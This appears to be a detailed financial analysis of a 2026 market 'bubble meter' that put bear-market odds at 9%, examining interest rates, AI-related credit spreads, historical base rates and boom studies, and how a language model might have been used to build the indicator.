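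The Fed had more to do with the 2000 peak. It raised its rate five times between June 1999 and 21 March 2000, and the index peaked three days after the fifth rise. Long-term yields had started to ease by then, but that dip did not mean the danger had passed. The yields averaged 6.49% in February and 6.33% in March, according to FRED's *Composite Yield on U.S. Treasury Bonds with Maturity over 10 Years*.

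The 2007 case is the best one for watching credit, but it also shows how hard that is. High-yield spreads were near a record low in May of that year, as CME Group's *Are Extremely Tight US Credit Spreads Underpricing Risk?* points out. During the first scare over subprime mortgages, a fund that holds high-yield bonds fell about 9% between the start of June and 27 July, by the prices in *High Yield Credit (HYG) in 2007*. By 19 September, a day after the Fed cut its rate by half a point, the fund had recovered to its high for the year. Shares peaked three weeks later. Someone who checked the bond market that week would have concluded that the trigger had already passed. But six months after the peak, the high-yield spread was above 7 percentage points.

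No trigger came before the 2020 peak. Interest rates had fallen over the previous year and credit spreads had narrowed. The pandemic then widened the high-yield spread from under 4 percentage points to almost 11 in about five weeks, while shares were falling.

The trigger for the 2022 bear market was harder to spot. The policy rate was still close to zero at the peak, and high-yield spreads had narrowed from 393 basis points at the start of 2021 to 310 at the end, according to *HY Credit Spread (OAS) in 2021*. The 10-year yield had risen 0.7 points, but only to 1.8%. A meter based on the policy rate and spreads would have shown no danger. The warning was in the 2-year Treasury yield, which had climbed from about 0.1% to 0.8% because investors expected the Fed to start raising rates. By the end of 2022, the Fed had raised the policy rate above 4%.

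The number of bear markets with a trigger depends on the definition. If a trigger means that rates or spreads moved at least one percentage point against borrowers in the year before the peak, only 1987 and 2000 had one. A looser definition that includes the credit scare of 2007 and the expected rate rises of 2021 brings the count to four. Credit spreads have the worst record of the measures in the table, because in four of the five cases they were narrower at the peak than a year earlier.

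Rising rates have also given false alarms. The 10-year Treasury yield rose from 5.6% in the last quarter of 1993 to 7.8% a year later, according to FRED's *Interest Rates and Price Indexes; 10-Year Treasury Yield, Level*. That rise was larger than those before the 1987 and 2000 peaks, but no bear market followed.

### Interest rates in the autumn of 2026

The Fed raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on 16 September 2026, its first increase since 2023, in a 12–0 vote (Federal Reserve, 2026). CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* linked the increase to inflation from soaring energy prices. At its October meeting, the Fed kept its target at 3.75% to 4%, with two members dissenting (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Traders were then betting on another increase in December.

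Bond investors moved further than the Fed. Yardeni reported that the 10-year yield touched 5.22% on 25 September and closed at 5.18%. It was 5.10% on 15 October, and in early November it dropped to 4.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). On 1 December, *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) attributed the return above 5% to stronger jobs data and a rebound in shares. On 4 December the yield was 5.05%, even after a report that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 85,000, according to *美國11月就業爆冷減少6千人 公債殖利率週五全面走低* (方, 2026). The Fed's next decision is due on 9 December.

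A 10-year yield of 5% is the highest since 2007, but yields that high were ordinary before then. FRED's *Interest Rates* lists annual averages of 8.4% for 1987 and 6.0% for 2000. The change matters more than the level, because companies and investors based their plans on the old rates. The yield rose about one percentage point between October 2025 and October 2026, almost exactly as much as in the year to March 2000.

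The policy rate looks less threatening, as it was slightly lower in October 2026 than a year earlier. But the 2-year Treasury yield, which roughly reflects the average policy rate investors expect over the next two years, was 4.83% on 4 December, nearly a full point above the middle of the Fed's target range. Investors were expecting several more increases, as they were at the start of 2022. Some economists' rules of thumb also implied a higher rate. Citi's *Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (2026) reported in August, when the policy rate was about 3.6%, that seven such rules tracked by the Cleveland Fed gave an average of 4.4%.

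Yardeni argues that yields rose mainly because the economy was growing faster than expected, so he doesn't consider their high level a bad sign. As evidence, he points to the week of 15 October, when yields fell despite two high inflation reports. He thinks they fell because investors feared that weaker AI spending would slow growth. In the example of the $100 share, the required return and the growth rate would, by his account, have risen together.

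Bond prices give him some support. 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) put the 10-year yield at 5.07% on 3 December and the yield on 10-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds at 2.93%. The difference, 2.1 percentage points, is roughly the inflation that investors expect, and it is too low to suggest panic about prices. But a high yield after inflation has other possible causes. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up rates worldwide by adding to the demand for capital. If so, the boom is making its own financing more expensive. The economy was also growing strongly before the market peaks of 1987 and 2000, but that did not protect shareholders. The claim that triggers have not emerged is weak for long-term rates.

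### A split credit market

Credit supports the meter much better, at least on average. By late September, lenders were cautious toward AI-related companies but were bidding actively for the bonds of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). The figures in the table come mainly from 杨's late-October bond market report, *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*, and EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The Baa estimate uses the October yield of 6.59% from Equibles' *Moody's Seasoned Baa Corporate Bond Yield* and the 10-year Treasury yield on 15 October.

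| Borrowers | Spread in autumn 2026 | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade companies | 87 basis points, late October | About 109 on average over ten years | 杨 |
| US companies rated Baa | About 150, October | 182 to 211 at the five past peaks | Estimate |
| Investment-grade companies worldwide | 129, 22 October | Widest since May 2025 | 杨 |
| SpaceX, bond due in 2046 | 279, 23 October | 13 wider than before | 杨 |
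| US companies rated CCC, the bottom of high yield | Above 1,200, late November | High-yield average near 280 in late May | EconoTimes; YCharts |

The late-May average is from YCharts' *US High Yield Master II Option-Adjusted Spread*, which puts the long-run average at 519 basis points. High-yield companies as a group were therefore still borrowing on easy terms in the spring.

CoreWeave's bonds, by contrast, fell below 80 cents on the dollar in mid-October, Yardeni noted, and debt that finances large data centres fell too. A five-year bond that pays 9% a year, for example, yields about 15% to someone who buys it at 80 cents. If Treasury bonds pay 5%, the spread is about 1,000 basis points, a level the whole high-yield market reached only in severe downturns. A company in that position can hardly issue the new bonds it needs to keep building.

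Some of the widening comes from heavy borrowing rather than fear of default. Investors have limited money for corporate bonds, and AI companies wanted a great deal of it. Meta said it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and its spending commitments grew from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion in October. SpaceX was seeking $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, at an interest rate of about 8.3% on the riskier part. Travis King of Voya Investment Management told reporters that good results from technology companies might only mean bigger spending plans. In that case spreads could widen on good news, and a meter that counted all widening as distress would give a false warning.

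Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 vary with what they include. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds, or around 8% of all investment-grade issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Bloomberg counted over $450 billion of AI-related debt from all companies by late October, and EconoTimes put the total at $705 billion a month later. John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson expects close to $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks investors can absorb it, though not smoothly.

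### Can lenders deflate the bubble without bursting it?

Yardeni's "happier spin" on more expensive credit depends on the difference between strong and weak borrowers. The most speculative projects lose their funding first, while the strongest companies keep building. These companies' balance sheets are so good that investors treat their bonds almost like government debt, or what Yardeni (2026) calls "proxy sovereigns" in *Is AI Useless?*.

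Yardeni gives several reasons why the damage should be limited. Money leaving AI bonds went into Treasury bonds and halted the rise in government yields, which helps other borrowers. Higher borrowing costs may not slow construction much, since shortages of labour and materials and local opposition were already holding it back. If some AI borrowers fail, he expects the industry's giants, with government protection, to "clean up the mess".

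The last point is in tension with the rest. Lenders are careful because they can lose money. If they expect Microsoft or the Treasury to rescue a failing data-centre company, they have less reason to refuse it a loan, which weakens the discipline that was supposed to deflate the bubble. A rescue would also help lenders more than shareholders, who often lose most of their investment when someone else takes over a failed company. The help from government bonds has been modest too. The 10-year yield fell after mid-October but was almost back to its earlier level by early December.

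Whether credit trouble spreads from weak borrowers depends mostly on how closely they are tied to everyone else. In 2015 and early 2016, lenders pulled back from oil and gas producers after the price of oil collapsed. Many of the weaker producers defaulted, yet the S&P 500 avoided a bear market. In 2007 lenders also pulled back first from the weakest borrowers, households with subprime mortgages. The damage spread beyond those households, which many officials had not expected, because banks around the world held securities based on the mortgages and nobody knew which banks would take the losses.

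On 26 November, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area is increasingly likely to reach others. Circular financing means that the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. One example from Yardeni's own commentary is Stargate, a $500 billion alliance in which OpenAI provides the demand for computing, SoftBank finds the money and Oracle builds the data centres. If OpenAI needs less computing than planned, Oracle loses revenue that it may need to repay its debts, and its lenders and chip suppliers could then lose money too.

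A smaller shock followed part of that route in September. New Mexico refused a permit for the gas pipeline that was to power Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt Oracle data centre, and Oracle declared that events beyond its control had halted the project. Yardeni reported that the banks that had funded construction were left with more loans than they had planned to keep. Their trouble began with the refused permit, not with a misjudgment of Oracle's credit.

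Anyone who relies on bond spreads will have trouble seeing some of the hyperscalers' obligations. The Bank of England puts their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The total includes existing debt as well as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that do not appear as debt on a balance sheet. These off-balance-sheet commitments don't trade in a market, so there is no spread on them to watch. The total is not an estimate of losses, and much of it will be ordinary spending that the companies can afford.

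The Bank's report says that spillovers between markets have so far been limited and that the British financial system has been resilient, which is what Yardeni would expect. The Bank doesn't predict a crash, but it and Yardeni disagree about what would happen in a worse shock. His argument depends on the strongest companies staying out of trouble, and by late October even they showed a few signs of strain. Meta told investors that financing was getting harder and that it wanted to raise money before competitors used up the available sources. Sharply wider spreads on Meta, Alphabet or Amazon bonds would be much stronger evidence against him than anything that happens to CoreWeave.

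### What low corporate interest costs do and don't rule out

The best reason to doubt a general credit crisis is how little American companies pay in interest. Citi calculated in August that corporate interest payments were about 1.3% of output, the lowest in 60 years and still falling. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s and the housing bubble of the 2000s, the figure averaged about 3.1% and was rising. Companies as a group also earned enough cash to pay for all their investment, although Citi conceded that some large technology companies did not.

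Citi's 1.3% figure is low partly because it responds slowly to changes in interest rates. Many companies borrowed for long terms when rates were low. If a company owes $10 billion at 3%, its annual interest bill is $300 million. If a tenth of that debt falls due each year and is replaced at 6.6%, the bill rises by only $36 million a year, and the full increase takes ten years. The 1.3% therefore reflects the rates of several years ago as well as today's. Long-term debt protects a company that doesn't need to refinance until 2031 from the bond market of 2026, but it doesn't help a company that needs new money every few months to pay for chips.

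AI debt is also so small relative to the economy that Citi's national figure would barely move even if every AI borrower were in serious trouble. At 7% interest, all $705 billion of this year's AI-related debt would cost the borrowers about $49 billion a year. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so that interest would raise Citi's figure by less than 0.2 points, leaving it under half its level in the earlier bubbles.

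This supports Yardeni's view that an economy-wide credit crunch is unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about the stock market, because a few large technology companies make up far more of the market than of the economy. A slump in AI spending could cause a bear market even while other American companies easily paid their modest interest bills.

### Do spreads widen before shares fall?

The historical record does not fully support Yardeni's claim in September that the credit market "always sees trouble coming before the stock market does". Economists at the Federal Reserve (2016) found that credit spreads increased significantly "prior to or during" most American recessions since the early 1970s, but they compared spreads with recessions, not with share prices. Share prices usually fall before a recession begins, so a spread that widens early in a recession may already be late for shareholders.

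Credit spreads have made their largest moves after shares had already begun to fall. The Fed's broad measure of corporate spreads reached its record of 7.9 percentage points in November 2008, 13 months after shares peaked, according to CEIC's *United States FRB Recession Risk*. High-yield spreads also passed 1,000 basis points in the 2001 recession, as the CFA Institute (2025) notes, when shares had been falling for a year. In 2025, spreads widened as shares fell. The high-yield spread rose from 287 basis points at the end of February to 461 on 7 April, according to *HY Credit Spread (OAS) in 2025*, while the S&P 500 fell almost 19% from its February peak, and both then recovered.

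Subtracting the part of spreads that reflects expected defaults leaves the excess bond premium, which measures how willing lenders are to take risks. This measure also gives false alarms. Between the summer of 2015 and February 2016 it climbed to levels last seen in early summer 2008, then dropped back in March. The Federal Reserve (2016) also warned users that the measure's entire history may change every month as companies revise their accounts. A test that uses today's version of the series would therefore give an investor in 2007 information that did not exist then.

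The autumn of 2026 fits Yardeni's rule better than most episodes, but only for AI companies' bonds. Reuters reported lenders' caution about AI borrowers on 22 September, the same day the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, closed at a record. CoreWeave's bonds and AI shares then fell together in mid-October. The average spread gave no such warning and hardly reacted even afterwards. Investment-grade spreads rose just 11 basis points while the S&P 500 lost nearly 10%, EconoTimes reported. Lenders may have been right to stay calm about companies with little connection to AI, but they were nearly as calm in October 2007 and were wrong then. For an AI bubble, AI companies' bonds look more useful to watch than the average spread, although one autumn is thin evidence.

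### What "not fully emerged" can mean

Different rules lead to different conclusions from the same data. The rules below are only examples, and each compares a monthly average with its value a year earlier.

| Possible rule | Past peaks it would have flagged | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield up at least 1 point | 1987, 2000 | Met |
| Policy rate up at least 1 point | 2000 | Not met |
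| Baa spread up at least 0.25 points | 2007 | Not met |

Someone could get an alarming result by choosing only the 10-year yield, which met its rule for a trigger, or a reassuring one by choosing the policy rate or average credit spreads, which did not. "Not fully emerged" is a fair description of all three together. A measure of the weakest borrowers, such as the CCC spread, would have added a second warning.

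But "fully" is a very demanding standard. If it means that both interest rates and credit spreads must have turned against borrowers, by these rules the triggers had not fully emerged at any of the five peaks. Only the two rules on rates were met in March 2000, and only the rule on spreads was met in October 2007. None of the three was met in February 2020 or January 2022. A meter that used this standard could have been just as reassuring in the month before each of those bear markets.

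## Turning similar past cases into a probability

The meter's third finding is that only 9% of the past cases resembling the present were followed by a bear market within two years. By comparison, about 29% of all months since 1950 were followed within two years by the start of a bear market. The meter therefore implies that a market in a bubble is about a third as likely as an ordinary one to enter a bear market within two years. This could be true, but it would take strong evidence to show it, and Yardeni Research does not appear to have published even the number of cases behind the 9%.

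### From history to a percentage

A figure of this kind usually comes from four steps:

1. Choose the measures that describe the present, such as the forward P/E, the credit spread and the change in the 10-year Treasury yield.
2. Set a rule for how close a past date must be on those measures to count as similar.
3. Collect every past date that passes.
4. Count how many of those dates came before a bear market, within a fixed time.

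The firm has made public the outcome it counts (a bear market), the time limit (two years) and the result. The measures, the rule and the list of dates do not appear to be available outside its paywall. It is also unclear from the public description whether the bear market is in the S&P 500 or in AI shares alone, and whether "within two years" refers to the peak or to the day the index is 20% below it, which sometimes comes more than a year later.

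A rule for choosing similar cases should bring in the ones people forget. In mid-October, Yardeni noted that critics compare the AI boom with the technology bubble of the late 1990s and the credit excesses before the financial crisis. Both were followed by bear markets, so counting only those two would give a rate of 100%. But people remember them because they ended badly, and a fair count must also include the booms that faded or continued.

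But a rule can also leave out the dangerous cases. Suppose a meter uses only two measures, the change in the 10-year yield over the past year and the spread on Baa bonds. For each past date, it takes the difference from October 2026 on each measure and divides it by the amount that measure typically varies, assumed here to be 1 point for the yield change and 0.5 points for the spread. It then squares the two results, adds them and takes the square root to get a single distance. The results for the last five market peaks are as follows.

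| Peak | Change in 10-year yield | Baa spread | Distance from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | +0.68 | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| August 1987 | +1.59 | 2.04 | 1.21 |
| March 2000 | +1.03 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| October 2007 | −0.20 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| February 2020 | −1.18 | 2.11 | 2.53 |

With a cut-off of 1.0, only the 2022 peak counts as similar. A cut-off of 1.25 adds 1987 and 2000, two of the worst crashes of the past half-century. The table shows that a small change in the cut-off, which no outsider would notice, can determine whether the sample includes the best-known crashes. It doesn't give a probability, because many months that weren't followed by a crash would also count as similar.

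Adding measures makes the comparison more exact but quickly reduces the number of past months that match. There have been about 900 months since 1950. If a fifth of them match the present on any one measure, and the measures are unrelated, about 7 months match on three measures at once and probably none on five.

### How many cases are behind the 9%?

A figure of 9% requires at least 11 cases, since one in 11 is 9.1%. Two in 22 and nine in 100 also round to 9%, but the three results are very different as evidence. The table gives a 95% interval for each, which is the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. It also gives the chance of seeing so few bear markets if the similar cases were no safer than average.

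| Bear markets among similar cases | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance of so few if the true rate is 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 0.2% to 41% | 13% |
| 2 in 22 | 1% to 29% | 3% |
| 9 in 100 | 4% to 16% | Below 0.01% |

One in 11 is therefore weak evidence. A similarity rule that picked dates at random would do at least as well about one time in eight. Nine in 100 would be strong evidence if the 100 cases were independent of one another.

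The matching months almost certainly wouldn't be independent cases. A meter that checks every month will find matches in clusters, because valuations and interest rates change slowly. January and February 1997 look nearly the same, and the two-year periods that follow them share 23 of their 24 months. If there is no bear market in the first period, there is unlikely to be one in the second, so counting February as another case adds hardly any information.

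Suppose 100 matching months come from eight separate booms, and only one boom, which supplied nine of the months, ended in a bear market. The meter would read 9%, but the evidence is one bear market in eight booms, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 53%. Long, calm booms also supply more months than short ones that crash, which lowers the percentage.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, faced this problem with 232 years of American share prices. They found 65 months in which the market had doubled over the previous three years. After ten of those months, the market lost the whole gain within five years, and after seven it doubled again. They warn that these 17 outcomes may reflect only one or two historical events, and that precise odds from such counts "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

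One remedy is to count each boom only once. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018), a study of booms in single industries, counts the first month in which an industry qualifies and then ignores that industry for two years. For the whole American market, the years since 1950 contain only 38 two-year periods that don't overlap, and a rule that accepted a third of them would leave about 13 cases. At that rate, a hundred independent cases would require about 600 years of American data, so most of them would have to come from other countries or from separate industries. Unless Yardeni Research used such data, the uncertainty around its 9% is probably closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one.

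### The base rate since 1950

The S&P 500 has had eleven bear markets since 1950, by closing prices.

| Peak | Down 20% by | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| August 1956 | October 1957 | 22% |
| December 1961 | May 1962 | 28% |
| February 1966 | August 1966 | 22% |
| November 1968 | January 1970 | 36% |
| January 1973 | November 1973 | 48% |
| November 1980 | February 1982 | 27% |
| August 1987 | October 1987 | 34% |
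| March 2000 | March 2001 | 49% |
| October 2007 | July 2008 | 57% |
| February 2020 | March 2020 | 34% |
| January 2022 | June 2022 | 25% |

The base rate is the share of months that fell within the 24 months before a peak. Those periods total 264 months, or 263 after removing the one-month overlap between the periods before the 2020 and 2022 peaks. There were 898 months from January 1950 through October 2024, the last month with a full two years of known results, so the base rate is 263 divided by 898, or 29%. Counting back from the dates in the middle column instead also gives 29%.

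The S&P 500 was near its high in mid-October 2026, so a fairer comparison leaves out the roughly 150 months in which a bear market was already under way. That raises the base rate to about 35%.

The 20% threshold also affects the estimate. The index fell by between 19% and 20% five more times, in 1976–78, 1990, 1998, 2011 and 2018. An investor would hardly have noticed the difference, but lowering the threshold to 19% raises the base rate from 29% to 41%. If the meter's similar cases include the months before some of those declines, its 9% would also be higher with the lower threshold. Eleven bear markets is also a small sample. The long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, so a true rate of 9% in favourable conditions is not absurd, though it is well below what someone with no other information should assume.

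### Can missing triggers make a bubble safer than average?

The obvious explanation for the low figure is that the similar cases, like the present, had high prices but no triggers. If bear markets need a trigger and none is in sight, even an overpriced market could be fairly safe for a while.

For the chance of a bear market within two years to be 9% when triggers are absent, the triggers would have to be visible in about four-fifths of the months in the two years before a bear market. This assumes that triggers are absent in 80% of the other months. In a sample of 1,000 months, with 290 in the two years before a bear market and 710 outside that period, triggers would be absent in 568 of the 710 months. They could then be absent in only 56 of the 290.

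The record since 1987 is not that good, because no trigger was present at two of the five peaks under the three example rules for interest rates and spreads. If triggers are absent before two bear markets in five, the same arithmetic gives 116 dangerous months and 568 safe ones, or a 17% chance of a bear market. The absence of triggers would then be reassuring, but only about half as much as the meter implies. Five peaks are too few to make this estimate reliable, and the calculation makes no adjustment for the bubble or for the 10-year yield, which had already met its rule in October 2026.

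It also makes the triggers look more reliable by checking them at the peak, when they have had the longest time to appear. A two-year forecast has to work much earlier. In the spring of 1999, the Fed had not yet made any of its five rate increases before the March 2000 peak. At the end of 2020, its policy rate was close to zero, and the market peaked about a year later. An investor checking interest rates on either date would have seen no trigger, yet a bear market began well within two years.

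The absence of triggers is better evidence about the next few months than about the next two years. Yardeni argues that bond investors are rationing money to weak AI borrowers, but those conditions can change quickly. In a September column, Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, wrote that the AI bubble could pop when the 10-year yield "decisively breaches" 5%, because large AI projects would then be harder to fund. The yield passed 5% within weeks but has since moved back and forth across that line, and it is unclear whether that counts as decisive.

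Analysts disagree about whether easy credit is a warning sign. Fortune (2025) described a Bank of America method that tracks ten signals that tend to come before market peaks. One of them is loosening credit, on the theory that easy lending is typical of the last stage of a boom. Under that method, the calm in most of the corporate bond market is a warning, while under the meter's it is a reason not to worry. Both could be right at different horizons, if easy credit builds up risks that tight credit later triggers, but a two-year forecast covers both stages.

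### What happened after earlier booms

Two studies have counted the outcomes of past booms using published rules. Both find that a boom raises the risk of a crash, but their estimates of the increase differ.

The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that nobody can identify bubbles in advance, because shares that have risen sharply do not perform unusually badly afterwards. To test this, Greenwood and colleagues studied 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. They counted an industry as booming if its shares returned at least 100% over two years, beat the market by at least 100 percentage points and had returned at least 50% over five years. The last condition excludes industries only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years.

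They found 40 booms, of which 21 ended in a crash. The average return over the following two years was nonetheless zero, in line with the market, so Fama was right about averages. The average hides two very different groups. The industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years, and the ones that didn't gained 46%. Lower and higher thresholds gave these results:

| Minimum rise over two years | US booms | Crashed | Foreign booms | Crashed |
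|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | 24% |

The study's most convincing result is the steady climb, which also appears in foreign markets. Its weakness is again the small number of independent cases, because the 21 American crashes fall into about eight clusters, such as four industries in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their statistical tests, but the 53% is still much less exact than it looks. Richardson (2018), in *Discussion of “Bubbles for Fama”*, also questioned whether the booms were really bubbles and the falls were crashes.

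Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014 and reached a much less alarming conclusion. He defined a boom as a doubling of the whole market within one calendar year, and a crash as a loss of at least half its value. Only three of the 72 booms were followed by a crash the next year (Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994). After five years, the market stood below half its level at the end of the boom year in 11 cases, and had at least doubled again in 19.

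Those 72 booms look rare and extreme, so he also counted markets that had doubled over three years, which includes the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Of these 460 cases, 4.6% halved in the next year, compared with a usual rate of about 2%. After five years, 10.4% were down by half, compared with a usual rate of about 6%, and 21.7% had doubled. He advises investors to remember the base rate, because most booms do not end in a crash and people who sell in every boom miss a lot of growth.

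Part of the gap between 53% and 4% arises because Greenwood and colleagues studied industries, while Goetzmann studied national markets, which contain many industries that seldom all collapse together. Much of the rest comes from how each study defined a crash. Greenwood and colleagues count a 40% fall from any point, including from a peak the industry reached after it first qualified. Goetzmann compares the market's level at the end of the boom with its level on one fixed later date. If a market rises by a third and then loses more than half its value, his one-year test may not count that as a crash, as happened with Venezuela after 1990.

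His paper lists the yearly values of all 72 markets, so readers can apply other definitions to the same booms. The first two rows below are his results, and the others are calculations from his list.

| What counts as a bad outcome | Booms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below half the boom-year level after one year | 3 of 72 | 4% |
| Below half after five years | 11 of 72 | 15% |
| Below half at the end of any of the five years | 18 of 72 | 25% |
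| A 40% fall from a year-end high within two years | 15 of 72 | 21% |
| A 20% fall from a year-end high within two years | 29 of 72 | 40% |

The same history therefore supports figures from 4% to 40%. The last row uses the outcome closest to the meter's, and its figure is more than four times the meter's. The 40% should not be applied to the S&P 500, because many of these markets were small, volatile and disrupted by war or collapsing currencies. Year-end values also miss some falls within the year. The table does show that readers can learn very little about danger from a percentage without knowing its definitions.

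The two-year limit has a similar effect. Greenwood and colleagues chose a strict limit so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to have been right in 2000. That is fair in a test of forecasting skill, but it can hide a danger from an investor deciding whether to hold shares. CAPE passed its 1929 peak in mid-1997, but the market didn't peak until March 2000, so a count like the meter's would record the summer of 1997 as a safe case. Yet at its low in October 2002, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its level at the end of June 1997.

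### Are booms dangerous or only volatile?

A deeper disagreement concerns what a boom means. Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the industry study with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. They found 48 booms in the modern data and 52 in the older set. In both sets, prices were flat on average after a boom, as in the original study. They interpret a boom as a sign of volatility, because an industry whose prices have just doubled has large price swings, and so both another surge and a collapse are more likely than usual.

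Greenwood and colleagues had considered that explanation and rejected it. Among industries with equally volatile shares, those that had doubled were still much more likely to crash, without a matching rise in the chance of another large gain. After a doubling, 53% of American industries crashed, while only 18% returned at least 40 percentage points more than Treasury bills over two years. Their case seems stronger for industries, where there are more booms to compare. The whole American market has had too few booms to test it.

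Whether booms are dangerous or only volatile, a bubble should raise the chance of a bear market above the base rate, because even volatility alone makes large moves in both directions more likely, including a 20% fall. Neither view explains why the meter's figure is well below average, so the case for that figure has to rest entirely on the triggers.

It is less clear which of these odds apply to AI shares. The Nasdaq-100 rose about 140% in the three and a half years to May 2026, an average pace of about 65% every two years. The whole market shared some of that gain, so large technology companies as a group did not come close to the 100% test. A narrower industry such as semiconductors may have. The S&P 500 itself gained about 78% in the three years to mid-October 2026. Goetzmann and colleagues found 158 months with a three-year gain of at least 75%. After 29 of them, or 18%, the market lost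 the whole gain within five years, and after 30 it gained another 75%. Losing the whole gain would take the S&P 500 from about 7,700 to 4,300, a far deeper fall than a bear market requires.

A crash in one industry doesn't always coincide with a bear market, but the two tend to occur together. In the 21 industry crashes, the whole American market returned an average of −13% over the two years. Technology is also a much larger part of the market in 2026 than most of those industries were. Technology and communication companies made up about 45% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. At that weight, a 40% fall in those two sectors would lower the index by about 18% even if all other stocks held steady.

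Booms that ended in a crash tended to have more new share issues, rising volatility, faster price increases towards the end and a higher CAPE for the whole market. Sales growth did not separate the American booms that crashed from those that didn't. This weakens the argument that strong business results make the AI boom safe, and it suggests that a meter would give a higher percentage if it matched on share issuance than on growth. With only 40 booms and many characteristics to try, some will seem to predict crashes by luck. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this and still found at least five characteristics that predicted returns. Any meter that chooses among many measures needs a similar correction.

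### The forecast of a 21% fall in 2027

Past peaks led another forecaster to nearly the opposite conclusion. Ma (2026), in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*, reported on 13 September that James Reilly of the consultancy Capital Economics expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,250 at the end of 2026 and drop to 6,500 by the end of 2027. Reilly wrote that most of the factors he considers were "at, or close to, levels that have preceded past stock market peaks". His list included:

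- a CAPE close to its dot-com peak, and share prices nearly as high relative to Treasury bonds as they were then
- expected earnings growth in line with the top of that boom
- heavy AI spending, with the combined free cash flow of the largest cloud companies likely to turn negative in 2027
- an index dominated by very few companies
- a surge of new shares, which in the past has meant that the end was months away, not years

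Reilly's list has no credit trigger, so he reaches a bear market without the one factor whose absence seems to lower the meter's reading. He also did not mention the rise in Treasury yields.

The two forecasts also use history in opposite directions. Reilly checks whether the present looks like past peaks, while the meter takes past dates that look like the present and counts how many came before a bear market. The meter's method is the right one for estimating a probability. Suppose all eleven peaks since 1950 had shown a certain set of warning signs, but the same signs had also appeared on 15 other occasions when no bear market followed. The signs would then have led to a bear market only 11 times in 26, or 42%.

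Bank of America's ten signals have the same gap. Fortune reported in October 2025 that about 70% of the signals had been present at major peaks, and that 60% were present at the time of the report. Those figures don't show how often the share reached 60% or 70% without a peak. The S&P 500 was higher a year later. The method does have a great advantage over the meter, because outsiders can see what it counts and how close the count is to the danger level.

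Reilly's forecast is less dramatic than the 21% figure suggests, because that fall is measured from a level the index had not yet reached. From its level of about 7,660 when he wrote, a fall to 6,500 is 15%. It would be a bear market only if the index first rose above 8,125, so his forecast of a bear market depends on his forecast of a rise. His forecast doesn't strictly contradict the meter, since a 9% chance still allows for a bear market. But an investor who believed the 9% would be unlikely to make a 21% fall the central case, and Reilly did so with most of the same public data.

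The estimate most comparable to the 9% comes from Yardeni himself. In September, Ma reported, Yardeni called developments in the oil and bond markets "unnerving" and raised his odds of a bearish outcome from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% for the "Roaring 2020s" scenario. Those odds cover the rest of the decade, or about 3.3 years. If the risk is the same every month, a 30% chance over that time is about 19% over two years. By a bearish outcome, Yardeni may mean something other than a bear market, and he may expect most of the danger to come late in the decade. If neither is true, then a month before the meter's release, the firm's president thought a bear market was about twice as likely as the meter implies.

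## Building a market indicator with an AI model

The 9% reading's reliability depends partly on what Claude did to produce it. Claude is a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text, and it can write computer code as well as prose. If Claude wrote a program that counts past cases by a fixed rule, anyone with the program could check it line by line, but if Claude picked the cases from memory, even Yardeni Research could not fully explain the choice. Claude's role is not public. The free parts of Yardeni's 17 October and 26 October posts discuss the risks of AI debt but don't mention the meter.

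### Four jobs a model can do

| Job | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that runs on the firm's data | The program runs but counts the wrong thing | A hand calculation gives a different number |
| Proposing indicators | The indicators match past crashes by luck or hindsight | The meter does well on old data and worse on new data |
| Setting weights or scores | The score reflects the leanings of the model or the user | The score changes with the wording, the order of the evidence or the model |
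| Recalling similar cases | Famous crashes crowd out forgotten booms, and some details are false | Dates and figures don't match the data, and no rule reproduces the list |

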